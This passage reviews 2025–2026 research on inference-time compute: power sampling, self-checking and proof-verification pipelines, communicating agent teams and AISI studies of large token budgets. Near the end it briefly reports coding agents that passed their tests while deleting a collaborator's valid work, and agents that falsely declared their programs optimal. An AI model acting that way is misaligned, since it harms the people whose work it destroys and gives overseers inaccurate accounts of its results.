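In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems. On MATH-500 it added between 2.4 and 3.5 points for three base models, compared with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Reinforcement learning added 13 points for each of the three. On the AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain:

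| Model and year | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences aren't meaningful, but the gain from a method that matched reinforcement learning should have been clear. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses that gave no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text may produce more of it.

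The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The later study sampled its baseline at a lower temperature, which removed much of the apparent gain on MATH-500, and its reinforcement learning used different problems. Its settings may also have made power sampling less effective. It divided a limit of 8,192 tokens into 16 blocks, so each was 512 tokens long instead of 192, but it kept ten revisions per block. Karan and Du warn that longer blocks need more revisions. More revisions might help on the AIME, but they would add to an already large amount of computation.

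Several teams made the method faster in 2026. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the revisions with a group of candidates that the model extends in parallel. A program regularly copies the candidates that best fit the target probabilities and drops the others. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation and scored 71.5% on MATH-500, while the original method took 28 times as long and scored 70.6%. The change mainly saves waiting time, since the hardware still has to compute all the candidates. Another version, Scalable Power Sampling, samples continuations to estimate how promising each possible next token is, and took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary generation.

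*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the revisions but concentrated them near tokens where the model was uncertain. On HumanEval, 57% of the blocks contained no such token, so the program could skip them. This made the method up to 12.6 times faster, with comparable or better accuracy in most tests.

Both teams tested on benchmarks like those in the original study, so their results don't answer the doubts raised by the AIME. The size of the original gains is also in some doubt. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% on HumanEval for Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, where Karan and Du had reported 32.9%. With the higher baseline, the original method's gain on that benchmark shrinks from 29 points to 12. Zhang and colleagues also cite Talwar and colleagues (2026), who found that best-of-n recovered most of power sampling's gains.

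### Used up, or only cheaper?

Training has made a trick redundant if applying the trick to the trained model no longer helps. The test has to include problems the model still gets wrong, because nothing can add much to a score of 97%. It also has to cover any amount of compute a user might reasonably pay for. By this standard, training seems to have made the "think step by step" prompt nearly redundant, but not voting, which still added about 9 points to the AIME scores of both o1 and R1-Zero.

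Training has merely reduced the compute a trick needs if the untrained model can get the same results by using the trick with more compute. The coverage results fit this description when a perfect verifier is available, since the untrained Qwen3-4B needed 256 attempts to catch up with its trained version. The power sampling results on the AIME don't fit it, because the untrained models stayed well behind despite the extra compute. Either training added something that power sampling can't supply, or the sampler needed far more revisions.

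A trick can meet both conditions. A model may have learned to check its work so well that a reminder adds nothing, while its version from before reinforcement learning could still match it with enough attempts and a good verifier. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to run both versions with and without the trick, using the same total number of tokens and the same method of choosing the answer. Outsiders can do this with small open models, but not with flagships such as GPT-6 Astra, whose developers don't release the earlier version.

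## Check-and-revise pipelines and agent teams, from 2025

Reasoning models still give different answers to the same question and can't always identify the right one. From 2025, researchers built procedures that use much more compute to check answers. In some, a model judges each of its own attempts dozens of times. In others, several agents work on one task and build on whatever passes a test. It wasn't obvious that these procedures would work, because a single round of self-review had lowered GPT-4's scores in 2023.

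### Fifty checks for every answer

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used a simple procedure on a large scale. Their model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out before Google trained models to reason at length. For each question:

1. The model writes 200 answers at a high temperature.
2. It checks each answer 50 times. In each check it rewrites the answer as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looks for errors and gives a verdict. The answer's score is the share of checks that found it right.
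3. If the three best answers score within 5 percentage points of one another and disagree, the model compares them in pairs, 100 times per pair, and the program returns the one that wins the most pairings. Otherwise it returns the answer with the highest score.

The table shows how many questions each method got right. The AIME column covers one of the two 2024 exams, and the LiveBench reasoning questions are logic and spatial puzzles.

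| Method | AIME (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench mathematics (200) | LiveBench reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Majority vote, 200 answers | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Majority vote, 1,000 answers | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 answers with checks | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| o1-preview, one answer | 7 | 428 | 131 | 95 |

Checking the answers helped, but taking five times as many votes made almost no difference. On one AIME question, 124 of the 200 answers were "1" and only one was correct, 601. The correct answer scored 98% on the checks, compared with 76% for the best wrong answer and 36% for the "1" answers, which would have won the vote.

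Each check of an AIME answer took about 13,000 tokens, so checking 200 answers 50 times each took 130 million tokens, or about $650 per question at $5 per million. Generating the 200 answers cost at most about $8, because each was limited to 8,192 tokens. At these prices the whole exam cost nearly $10,000, and checking got four more answers right than the vote did.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the cost. Giving each answer ten preliminary checks and dropping the weak answers cuts it to about $200, and using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, for the checks cuts it to about $12. With Flash as the checker, the system still solved 7 AIME questions, but it got 456 MATH questions right, slightly fewer than the plain vote did.

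Among questions with at least one right answer in the pool, accuracy rose with the number of answers, even though a larger pool gives the checker more chances to choose a wrong one. The proposed explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to include a right answer that is also clearly argued, which is easier to check. The tests stopped at 200 answers, so they don't rule out the decline that scoring models showed with larger numbers.

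The comparisons in step 3 also mattered. Without them, the system got 457 MATH questions right, again fewer than voting did. The model is bad at finding errors unaided, and a disagreement between two answers shows it where to look. Models of the time needed a lot of help finding errors. On a set of difficult pairs, GPT-4o picked the right answer 43% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56%, when guessing would give 50%. The reasoning model o1-preview was right 84.5% of the time.

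Each result comes from one run, and the AIME set has only 15 questions. The comparison with o1-preview is also uncertain because the table uses its published scores. When Zhao and colleagues ran it themselves, it did worse on the AIME (26%) but solved 77% of the reasoning puzzles, compared with 69% for the older model with checks. With either set of scores, the trained model did roughly as well in one attempt as the older model did with 10,000 checks.

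### A pipeline for Olympiad proofs

Checking is harder to avoid when the answer is a proof, because a program can't count votes among proofs. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems, and each needs a complete argument. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model both write and check its proofs, without web search, code or other tools:

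1. **Draft.** The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tells the model to report partial results if it can't finish.
2. **Improve.** The model reviews the draft and continues working on it.
3. **Verify.** In a separate call, the model acts as a grader. It goes through the proof line by line and lists problems without trying to fix them. A "critical error" breaks the argument, such as a false calculation. A "justification gap" is a step that may be true but needs a better reason.
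4. **Review the report.** The model can go over the list and delete complaints that are mistaken. This step is optional.
5. **Correct.** The model revises the proof, or rewrites a passage more clearly if it disagrees with a complaint. The new version goes back to step 3.
6. **Accept or reject.** The pipeline accepts a proof that passes five checks and gives up on one that keeps having serious faults.

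The whole procedure can run many times from fresh drafts. Step 2 helps partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and nearly always ran out while drafting. A second call gave it another 32,768.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes verification much stricter. If each check misses a certain flaw 30% of the time, and the checks err independently, a flawed proof passes all five about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5). But a sound proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time, so the pipeline needs more rounds. A flaw that the model misses every time would still pass all five. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's accuracy, but their impression was that it seldom missed critical errors and often flagged trivial gaps.

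The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. (The paper gives this as about 85.7%, which would be 36 of the 42 available points, but five out of six is 83.3%.) MathArena, which tests models on new competitions, provided the baseline. It had each model write 32 solutions and select the one it rated best. Human graders then marked the selected solutions, which scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

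That is a huge gap, but the two sides of the comparison differ in several ways. The baseline had 32 attempts, whereas the pipeline could restart as often as it needed to. Human graders marked the baseline's answers, while Huang and Yang offer the pipeline's full proofs as evidence. In the first experiments, Gemini also received hints to try induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. It later solved both without hints, using more computation. Such hints may therefore save a lot of search without being essential.

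MathArena's own test of the pipeline is more convincing, because outsiders ran it on new problems and the gain was 37 points. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 competition for university students, which took place after the code came out. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd. The comparison still doesn't hold compute equal.

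All three models failed on Problem 6 of the Olympiad. Gemini's attempt relied on the false assumption that every tile in a grid had to lie entirely on one side of the uncovered squares. More rounds of checking don't help much when the model lacks the right idea.

### Evolving a program

When software can give each attempt a numerical score, a system can work on several drafts at once. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) keeps a database of programs. It shows some of the better ones to a language model, asks for a change, runs and scores the result, and stores it for later rounds. GEPA does much the same with prompts. Solvers for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the coloured-grid puzzles that Greenblatt attempted, have used a similar loop that scores attempts on each puzzle's example pairs.

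Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, describe two directions this work has since taken. Some systems now update the model's weights while it works on the problem, so they are no longer purely inference-time methods. Others drop the fixed procedure and let several agents decide which earlier result to build on. One of these, CORAL, used four Claude Opus 4.6 agents with a shared memory and held the best published score on a packing problem in 2026.

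Such records don't separate the effect of the agents' exchanges from the effect of making more attempts. Four agents make four attempts, and choosing the best one (best-of-n) would improve the result even if the agents never communicated.

### Agents that share a directory

To separate the two effects, Park and colleagues compared a team of *k* communicating agents with the best of *k* agents working alone, using the same model and resources for each agent.

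The agents in a team had no roles and no manager. They shared a directory with an append-only log. Each agent first claimed a numbered slot and declared an approach that no other agent had taken, then posted results, failures and instructions for reproducing them. The prompt told agents to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and to keep at least one variation of their own, so that the team wouldn't settle on one idea too soon.

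The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games, each with six to ten levels. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 64 solo runs on each of the 25 public games, and teams of three and of five made 20 runs on each. A team solved a game if any member cleared every level.

| | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
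| Games solved, independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Games solved, communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |
| Tokens those agents need, compared with the team | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |

So each team did as well as roughly four to seven times as many independent agents. Part of this advantage comes from the teams using nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents.

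Most of the improvement came from a few games, and the team of five failed every run on 21 of the 25. It solved the game FT09 every time, while the best of five independent agents solved it 40% of the time. It solved LP85 in 65% of its runs, while single agents failed in all 64 of theirs. The difference on LP85 is too large to be luck, and it shows that a team can sometimes solve a game that a single agent almost never solves.

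The figure of 33 agents is much less certain. The published rates imply that the 1,600 solo runs included only eight wins, six on FT09 and one on each of two other games. For each of those two games, a random 33 of the 64 runs would include the only win 52% of the time, yet these two wins supply about half of the solo score that matches the team's. If single agents had won each of the two games twice, about 21 agents would have been enough to match the team. The evidence that the advantage grows with team size is weak for the same reason.

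Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of moves, as many as a whole team had. Its success rate on the later levels of LP85 never exceeded 10%, and it never finished another game. In these tests, extra moves did not make up for the lack of a team, but the researchers had picked two games on which communication helped.

Teams beat the best earlier results on two engineering tasks. In the packing problem, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three Sonnet agents and 60 single agents each had three hours per run, so both groups had the same total working time. The best team scored 0.945 and the best single agent 0.883, compared with CORAL's 0.894.

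The logs of the winning run show that one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and the score hardly moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the description in the log, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of every piece. A third gave extra credit to placements that touched the walls of the box. Luck also played a part. Teams of four with up to 72 hours reached only 0.922 and 0.910, probably because each model had only two runs.

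The other task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. Four communicating GPT-5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours. The best of four independent agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution is 2,461 bytes.

### When sharing helps

A small model from Park and colleagues explains why sharing can help even when nobody can split the task into parts. Suppose a solution needs *m* improvements in a row, and agent *i* would take time *X_ij* to find improvement *j*. Independent agents succeed when the fastest of them has gone through the whole sequence. A team moves on as soon as any member makes the next improvement:

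T_independent = min_i Σ_j X_ij

T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij

If one agent needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, and another needs four hours and two, each takes six hours alone. If they share results, the first agent finishes step one in an hour and the second then finishes step two in two hours, so the team takes three hours. With only one step, the two formulas give the same time, so sharing results saves no time.

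The model assumes that agents recognise an improvement, can adopt it immediately, and then continue to search independently. If they all copy the same idea and pursue it in the same way, five agents may achieve no more than one or two would.

Agent teams can do worse early in a run or when they have to share a limited number of moves. On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents did better than the team until each agent had used about 400,000 output tokens, because the team first spent effort on coordination. A team of five also did worse than a single agent when its members had to share the moves normally allowed to one. The team working on the digit program was behind for the first hour.

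Progress is harder to measure on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, because the official tests run only at the end and earlier feedback may cover only some of the requirements. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks, and a team of two solved 60.7%. When two agents worked independently, at least one succeeded on 62.4% of the tasks.

The last figure is coverage. A user who picked one of the two results at random would get 52.5%, so even here the team might be the better choice. There were only two team runs and four solo runs, and the gap between 60.7% and 62.4% is one or two tasks.

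### Ten teams of ten

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents, while Park's teams had at most five. (This is not the Wang whose team introduced self-consistency.) They gave Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, 12 long tasks with automatic scoring, from speeding up neural-network code on graphics processors to exploiting a known browser flaw. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and team members shared a forum.

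Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average. They also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. On each of those four tasks, the single team of 100 did worse than a single team of 64.

The reason for using several small teams is easiest to see in the arithmetic. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* runs is

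μ + σ · a_N

where *a_N* is the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws. It grows very slowly, from 1.54 for 10 draws to 2.51 for 100. On one task, which was to classify the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula gives about 82 for the best of 100 agents and 92 for the best of ten teams. Ten times fewer draws cost the teams some luck, but their higher average more than makes up for it. One team of 100 has a single draw and gains nothing from selection.

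The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, but did badly where many runs failed or reached a maximum score. The evidence on big teams is weaker because there were only one to five runs of each size, and in the largest teams the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have hidden useful older ones. Copying may also have hurt performance. In one run of a small team, six of eight teammates resubmitted another teammate's new best solution within ten minutes.

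In some teams of ten, one agent managed the work and the others could communicate only with it. These teams scored below both the forum teams and independent agents on all three tasks tested. The workers spent time waiting for the manager.

More messages don't necessarily help either. Their content and whether agents need it seem to matter more than their number. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) added a messaging tool to teams with a lead agent. Scores didn't change for the two stronger models and fell by 4.4 to 7.1 points for the weakest. Most messages went to the lead, which was already receiving each worker's results. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask another agent only when a trained component determines that they need information. Using this method, teams of five, seven and nine agents beat independent agents on simulated phone apps and online shopping,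 by up to 17.5 points on one measure.

Teams of a cheap model can sometimes match an expensive one. Teams of Qwen3.8-27B scored higher than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents on four of eight tasks and lower on the other four, for the same price. Teams add less when the model is already good at the task. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, single agents soon reached the top score on the easier tasks, and the teams' advantage remained clear only on the hard ones. Teams presumably also add less on ARC-AGI-3, which Park's team says GPT-6 Astra now solves easily.

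### Formal proofs by teams

Formal proofs suit teams of agents unusually well. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects every lemma, so an agent can build on another agent's lemma without reading its proof, and one agent's mistake can't spread unnoticed to the others' work. Mathematicians can also divide a long proof into precisely stated lemmas for many agents to work on at once.

Wang and colleagues' 12 tasks included one formalisation task, based on Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The best of 100 independent agents earned 19.0 points out of 100, and the best of ten teams earned 54.8, the teams' largest advantage on any task. A single agent averaged only 3.5 points, so agents working alone rarely got far enough for more attempts to help.

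### How far swarms can scale

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that much larger groups of agents would be much more capable. Naam argues that extra agents mainly help by solving many problems sooner, and that on harder problems the gains shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Naam therefore finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems, but concedes that there is less experimental data than one would like.

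The formula for the best of *N* runs supports Naam's view. Going from ten teams to a million would raise the expected best score by only about 3.3 standard deviations, while using 100,000 times as much compute. The drop in performance from teams of 64 to teams of 100 also fits this view.

The philosopher Toby Ord has tried to estimate the loss. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, and the team could finish in half the time. Ord estimates that, in general, using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving a single agent only three to five times as many tokens. If that held for larger groups, 100 agents would be equivalent to one agent with roughly 9 to 25 times the tokens. Ord had hoped for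 a lower figure, because this one is high enough that AI systems could speed up AI research considerably.

Ord's discount compares a team with one agent that works for longer, while Park's multiplier mostly compares a team with several agents that never communicate. A team can easily do better than isolated agents and still use tokens less efficiently than one agent that remembers everything it has done. The two findings do conflict on the two games where a single agent with five times the moves lost to a team of five.

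Five agents regularly solved the game LP85, which single agents never did. That is more than a gain in speed, so it counts against the strongest version of Naam's claim. But the experiments with 100 agents give little reason to expect a similar gain from each further increase. Park and colleagues mention a much larger case, a result on the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI credited to about 10,000 agents running at once. It shows that a group of that size can produce important mathematics, but not whether 100 agents would have been enough.

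The gain from swarms also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* expects large gains only on tasks that divide into parts with little shared context, but suggests that most economically relevant work divides this way. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that research can be held back either by a shortage of workers or by poor methods for dividing and combining their work. If poor methods are what limit agents today, better organisation could raise that limit without a better model. Splitting one team of 100 into ten teams of ten was a very simple change of this kind.

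## Large token budgets and their cost, 2026

A single agent can also work for longer. Most tests stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, turns or minutes. These limits keep testing affordable, but they make it hard to tell whether an agent failed because the task was beyond its ability or because the limit was too low. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how much these limits affect test results.

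The budgets sound enormous partly because they include the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent calls the model again after each command, and each call processes the history so far. With a history of 100,000 tokens, 100 calls use about 10 million tokens, even if the model writes only 1,000 tokens each time.

### Three simple changes

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. They tested six of the models, three generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. For the other two, both cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results from an overlapping set of models.

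They made the same three changes everywhere:

1. **Larger budgets.** On the five main benchmarks, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens.
2. **Summaries.** When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. This let it continue past the amount of text it can take in at once.
3. **Repeated submissions.** The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. After each one, a prompt invited it to refine the answer or try something substantially different. The program ended the run if a second model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent.

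Each model ran ten times on each task. In five runs, it received only a message that its answer "has been saved". In the other five, it received oracle feedback, which on HealthBench was the number of points it had earned.

The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the level tested. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Tested budget, in tokens | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
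|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because the token budget grew by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in budget, they rose nearly as much as scores on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The usual budget is also uncertain because TerminalBench limits time instead of tokens. The figure of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to its longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes.

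That explains why AISI reported a much larger effect on software tasks in a July 2026 follow-up, where raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Much of the gain on these two benchmarks seems to come at budgets that some published tests already allow.

HealthBench scores do look flat. Using more than 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement, and every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On this benchmark, the model has no tools and, except in the oracle runs, nothing to check its answer against.

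The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it is based on only 12 problems, and a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The gains also varied widely between models, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the performance of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off at smaller budgets than that of most of their successors. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis of single tasks, the later models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks and solved them more reliably on all but HealthBench, but they needed fewer tokens per solved task on only four. A test with a small budget can therefore miss part of the difference between an old model and a new one.

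Readers of published scores often can't correct for this. The team reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### What resubmitting adds

Some of the improvement came from letting the model answer again. This table compares the first submission in a run with the best result after all of them:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with oracle feedback, in points |
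|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant only for Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, the published figures imply that models were right about 24% of the time on their first submission in either condition. Resubmitting raised their accuracy to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it.

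Oracle feedback rules out each wrong answer, which prompts the model to keep searching. Without feedback, 98% of the runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens. A larger budget would have made little difference on this benchmark, since the models had usually stopped searching long before the limit.

On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the runs without feedback used up all 10 million tokens. Without feedback, models needed 14 submissions to get 90% of the gain from resubmitting, compared with five with feedback. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, they needed three submissions with or without feedback.

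In all these figures, a run counts as solved if any submission is correct, even one that the model later replaces. For example, if a model submits 30, 42 and then 17, and the answer is 42, the run counts as solved, but a user without the answer key has no good reason to choose 42. Part of the gain therefore comes from coverage within a single run, which leaves the same selection problem as repeated sampling.

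That part is largest on HealthBench, where models often revised good answers into worse ones. On SWE-Bench Pro, they tended to keep a correct solution once they had found it, so a user who took the last submission would lose little. A small pilot suggests that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Oracle feedback is realistic only where something outside the model can check the work, such as a complete set of software tests or a proof checker.

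### One long run or several shorter ones

The same token budget can also be split among several independent runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, a single run with the full budget succeeded 41.7% of the time, while at least one of ten runs with a tenth of the budget each succeeded 60.6%. On HealthBench, splitting the budget this way raised the success rate from 50.1% to 78.4%. But on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the rate rose by only 2.8 points, and in practice some of that gain would be lost in choosing among the ten results.

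Splitting the token budget across several runs also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even when a single success among the ten counted as a solve. Ten short runs overtook one long run only at around 9 or 10 million tokens on FrontierMath, and at about 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam.

A likely reason is that a short run may end before it makes any progress. *SEAR* (2026) tested this with agents that write programs to control robots, comparing one 60-minute session with the best of three 20-minute sessions. GPT-5.6 Sol usually had its first success within 20 minutes and gained only 2.9 points from the long session. The other four models usually needed longer and gained between 14.5 and 31.9 points.

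*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Liu and colleagues, who let coding agents work for up to 100 million tokens in one session. At first the agents improved faster than independent sampling, but they fell behind it as the sessions grew. A long history takes tokens to reread and can make an agent behave worse. In one of the paper's own examples, agents speeding up code for graphics processors kept declaring their programs optimal and waiting, despite restarts and prompts to continue.

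More tokens also do little when the agent can't detect its mistake. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks in which the workspace changed while they worked. Between 500,000 and 4 million tokens, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by 0.8 to 2.7 points. Going from 4 to 16 million added less than 0.3 points in total, and the success rate stayed between 7% and 12%. Some agents passed the original tests for their task while deleting a collaborator's valid work. An agent that relies on those tests has no reason to spend its remaining tokens looking for the damage.

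### How many tokens a longer task needs

If people need longer for a task, agents tend to need more tokens. In its July follow-up, AISI compared the two for 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, using the fewest tokens with which any agent had solved each one. The relationship was roughly a power law,

tokens ≈ c · h^β

where *h* is the time a skilled person would take, *c* is a constant, and *β* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

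AISI's rough guide is thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Those figures rise too fast to fit the formula. Even with β = 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, and a task that takes a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many as the hour-long one. The figures fit only if "thousands" means hundreds of thousands, so it's better to rely on the exponent.

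The power law describes the cheapest successful run on each task, and an ordinary run can use far more tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the number of tokens agents used on 500 software issues with experts' ratings of how long each issue would take. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About 7% of the issues rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour.

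These results are compatible because most of those issues fall in a narrow range of difficulty, while AISI's tasks take anywhere from a very short time to many hours. How long a task takes a person seems to be a decent guide to whether it needs 1 million tokens or 50 million, but a poor guide to whether it needs 1 million or 2 million.

Small reasoning models show a similar pattern on problems whose size researchers can control. Eliassi-Rad (2026) reports in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* that output length grew as a power law with problem size. The larger models in the series solved more problems but didn't consistently use fewer tokens. The chance of a right answer also fell roughly exponentially as problems grew, so increasing the token budget with problem size doesn't guarantee a solution.

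Long tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. This affects the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes with 80% success. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

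Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon. The power law alone would suggest that tasks seven times as long need only about four to seven times as many tokens. However, the power law is based on the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, whereas the horizon requires a single model to succeed four times out of five, which takes considerably more tokens.

The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. In 2023, Davidson's team proposed a safety margin for improvements that users find after release. In this case, a developer could measure much of that improvement before release by running the test for longer.

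Even 50 million tokens may not be enough for the longest tasks. AISI mentions MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. On tasks that would take an engineer weeks, one recent model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models couldn't.

### Budgets beyond those used in training

A reasoning model learns from attempts of limited length, so it may not be able to use a much larger budget later. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two cases. In the first, extra compute helps only up to the amount per task that the model used in training. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, it keeps helping beyond that amount. If a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning per task, raising the budget to a million tokens would help only in the second case.

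A single very long training task could distort this definition, since the model would learn little from it. Tillman therefore sets the boundary, *N*, so that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. Two numbers then describe the extrapolation. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares the actual gain beyond *N* with the gain that the earlier trend predicts:

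score(x) = f(N) + p · [f(x) − f(N)]

Here *f* is a curve fitted to the scores for budgets up to *N*, and *x* is a larger budget. Suppose the score is 50% at N = 100,000 tokens and has been rising by 10 points with every tenfold increase in budget. The trend predicts 60% at a million tokens. If the model scores 55% there, the slope is 0.5. If its score stops improving at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

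Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 gained little from token budgets larger than those used in training, and that developers began to overcome this limit only within the last year, perhaps only in some fields. The timing fits the findings of *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026. AISI reports that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from failures, while models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual test budget.

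The small model that Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with a 4,000-token limit is an example of the first case. Forcing it to reason for longer didn't improve its AIME score, but its training may have been too short for us to infer much about flagship models from this result.

But a token budget that is large for a test may not be large compared with training. Developers don't publish how much compute their models use per training task. If the newer models trained on runs of tens of millions of tokens, they could gain from budgets up to 50 million tokens without extrapolating beyond their training. AISI's results show that newer models can work productively for longer, but they don't establish which of the two explanations is right.

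The answer affects how much further progress will cost. If models extrapolate well, a developer can train a model on tasks that take a few hours and get useful work from it on tasks that take several days. Otherwise, each extension requires training on longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to run. Extrapolation would also make safety tests harder, because testers couldn't assume it was safe to stop at the training budget. Someone could test the idea fairly directly by training several versions of an open model, each with a different known limit, and then measuring each version at 10 and 100 times its limit.

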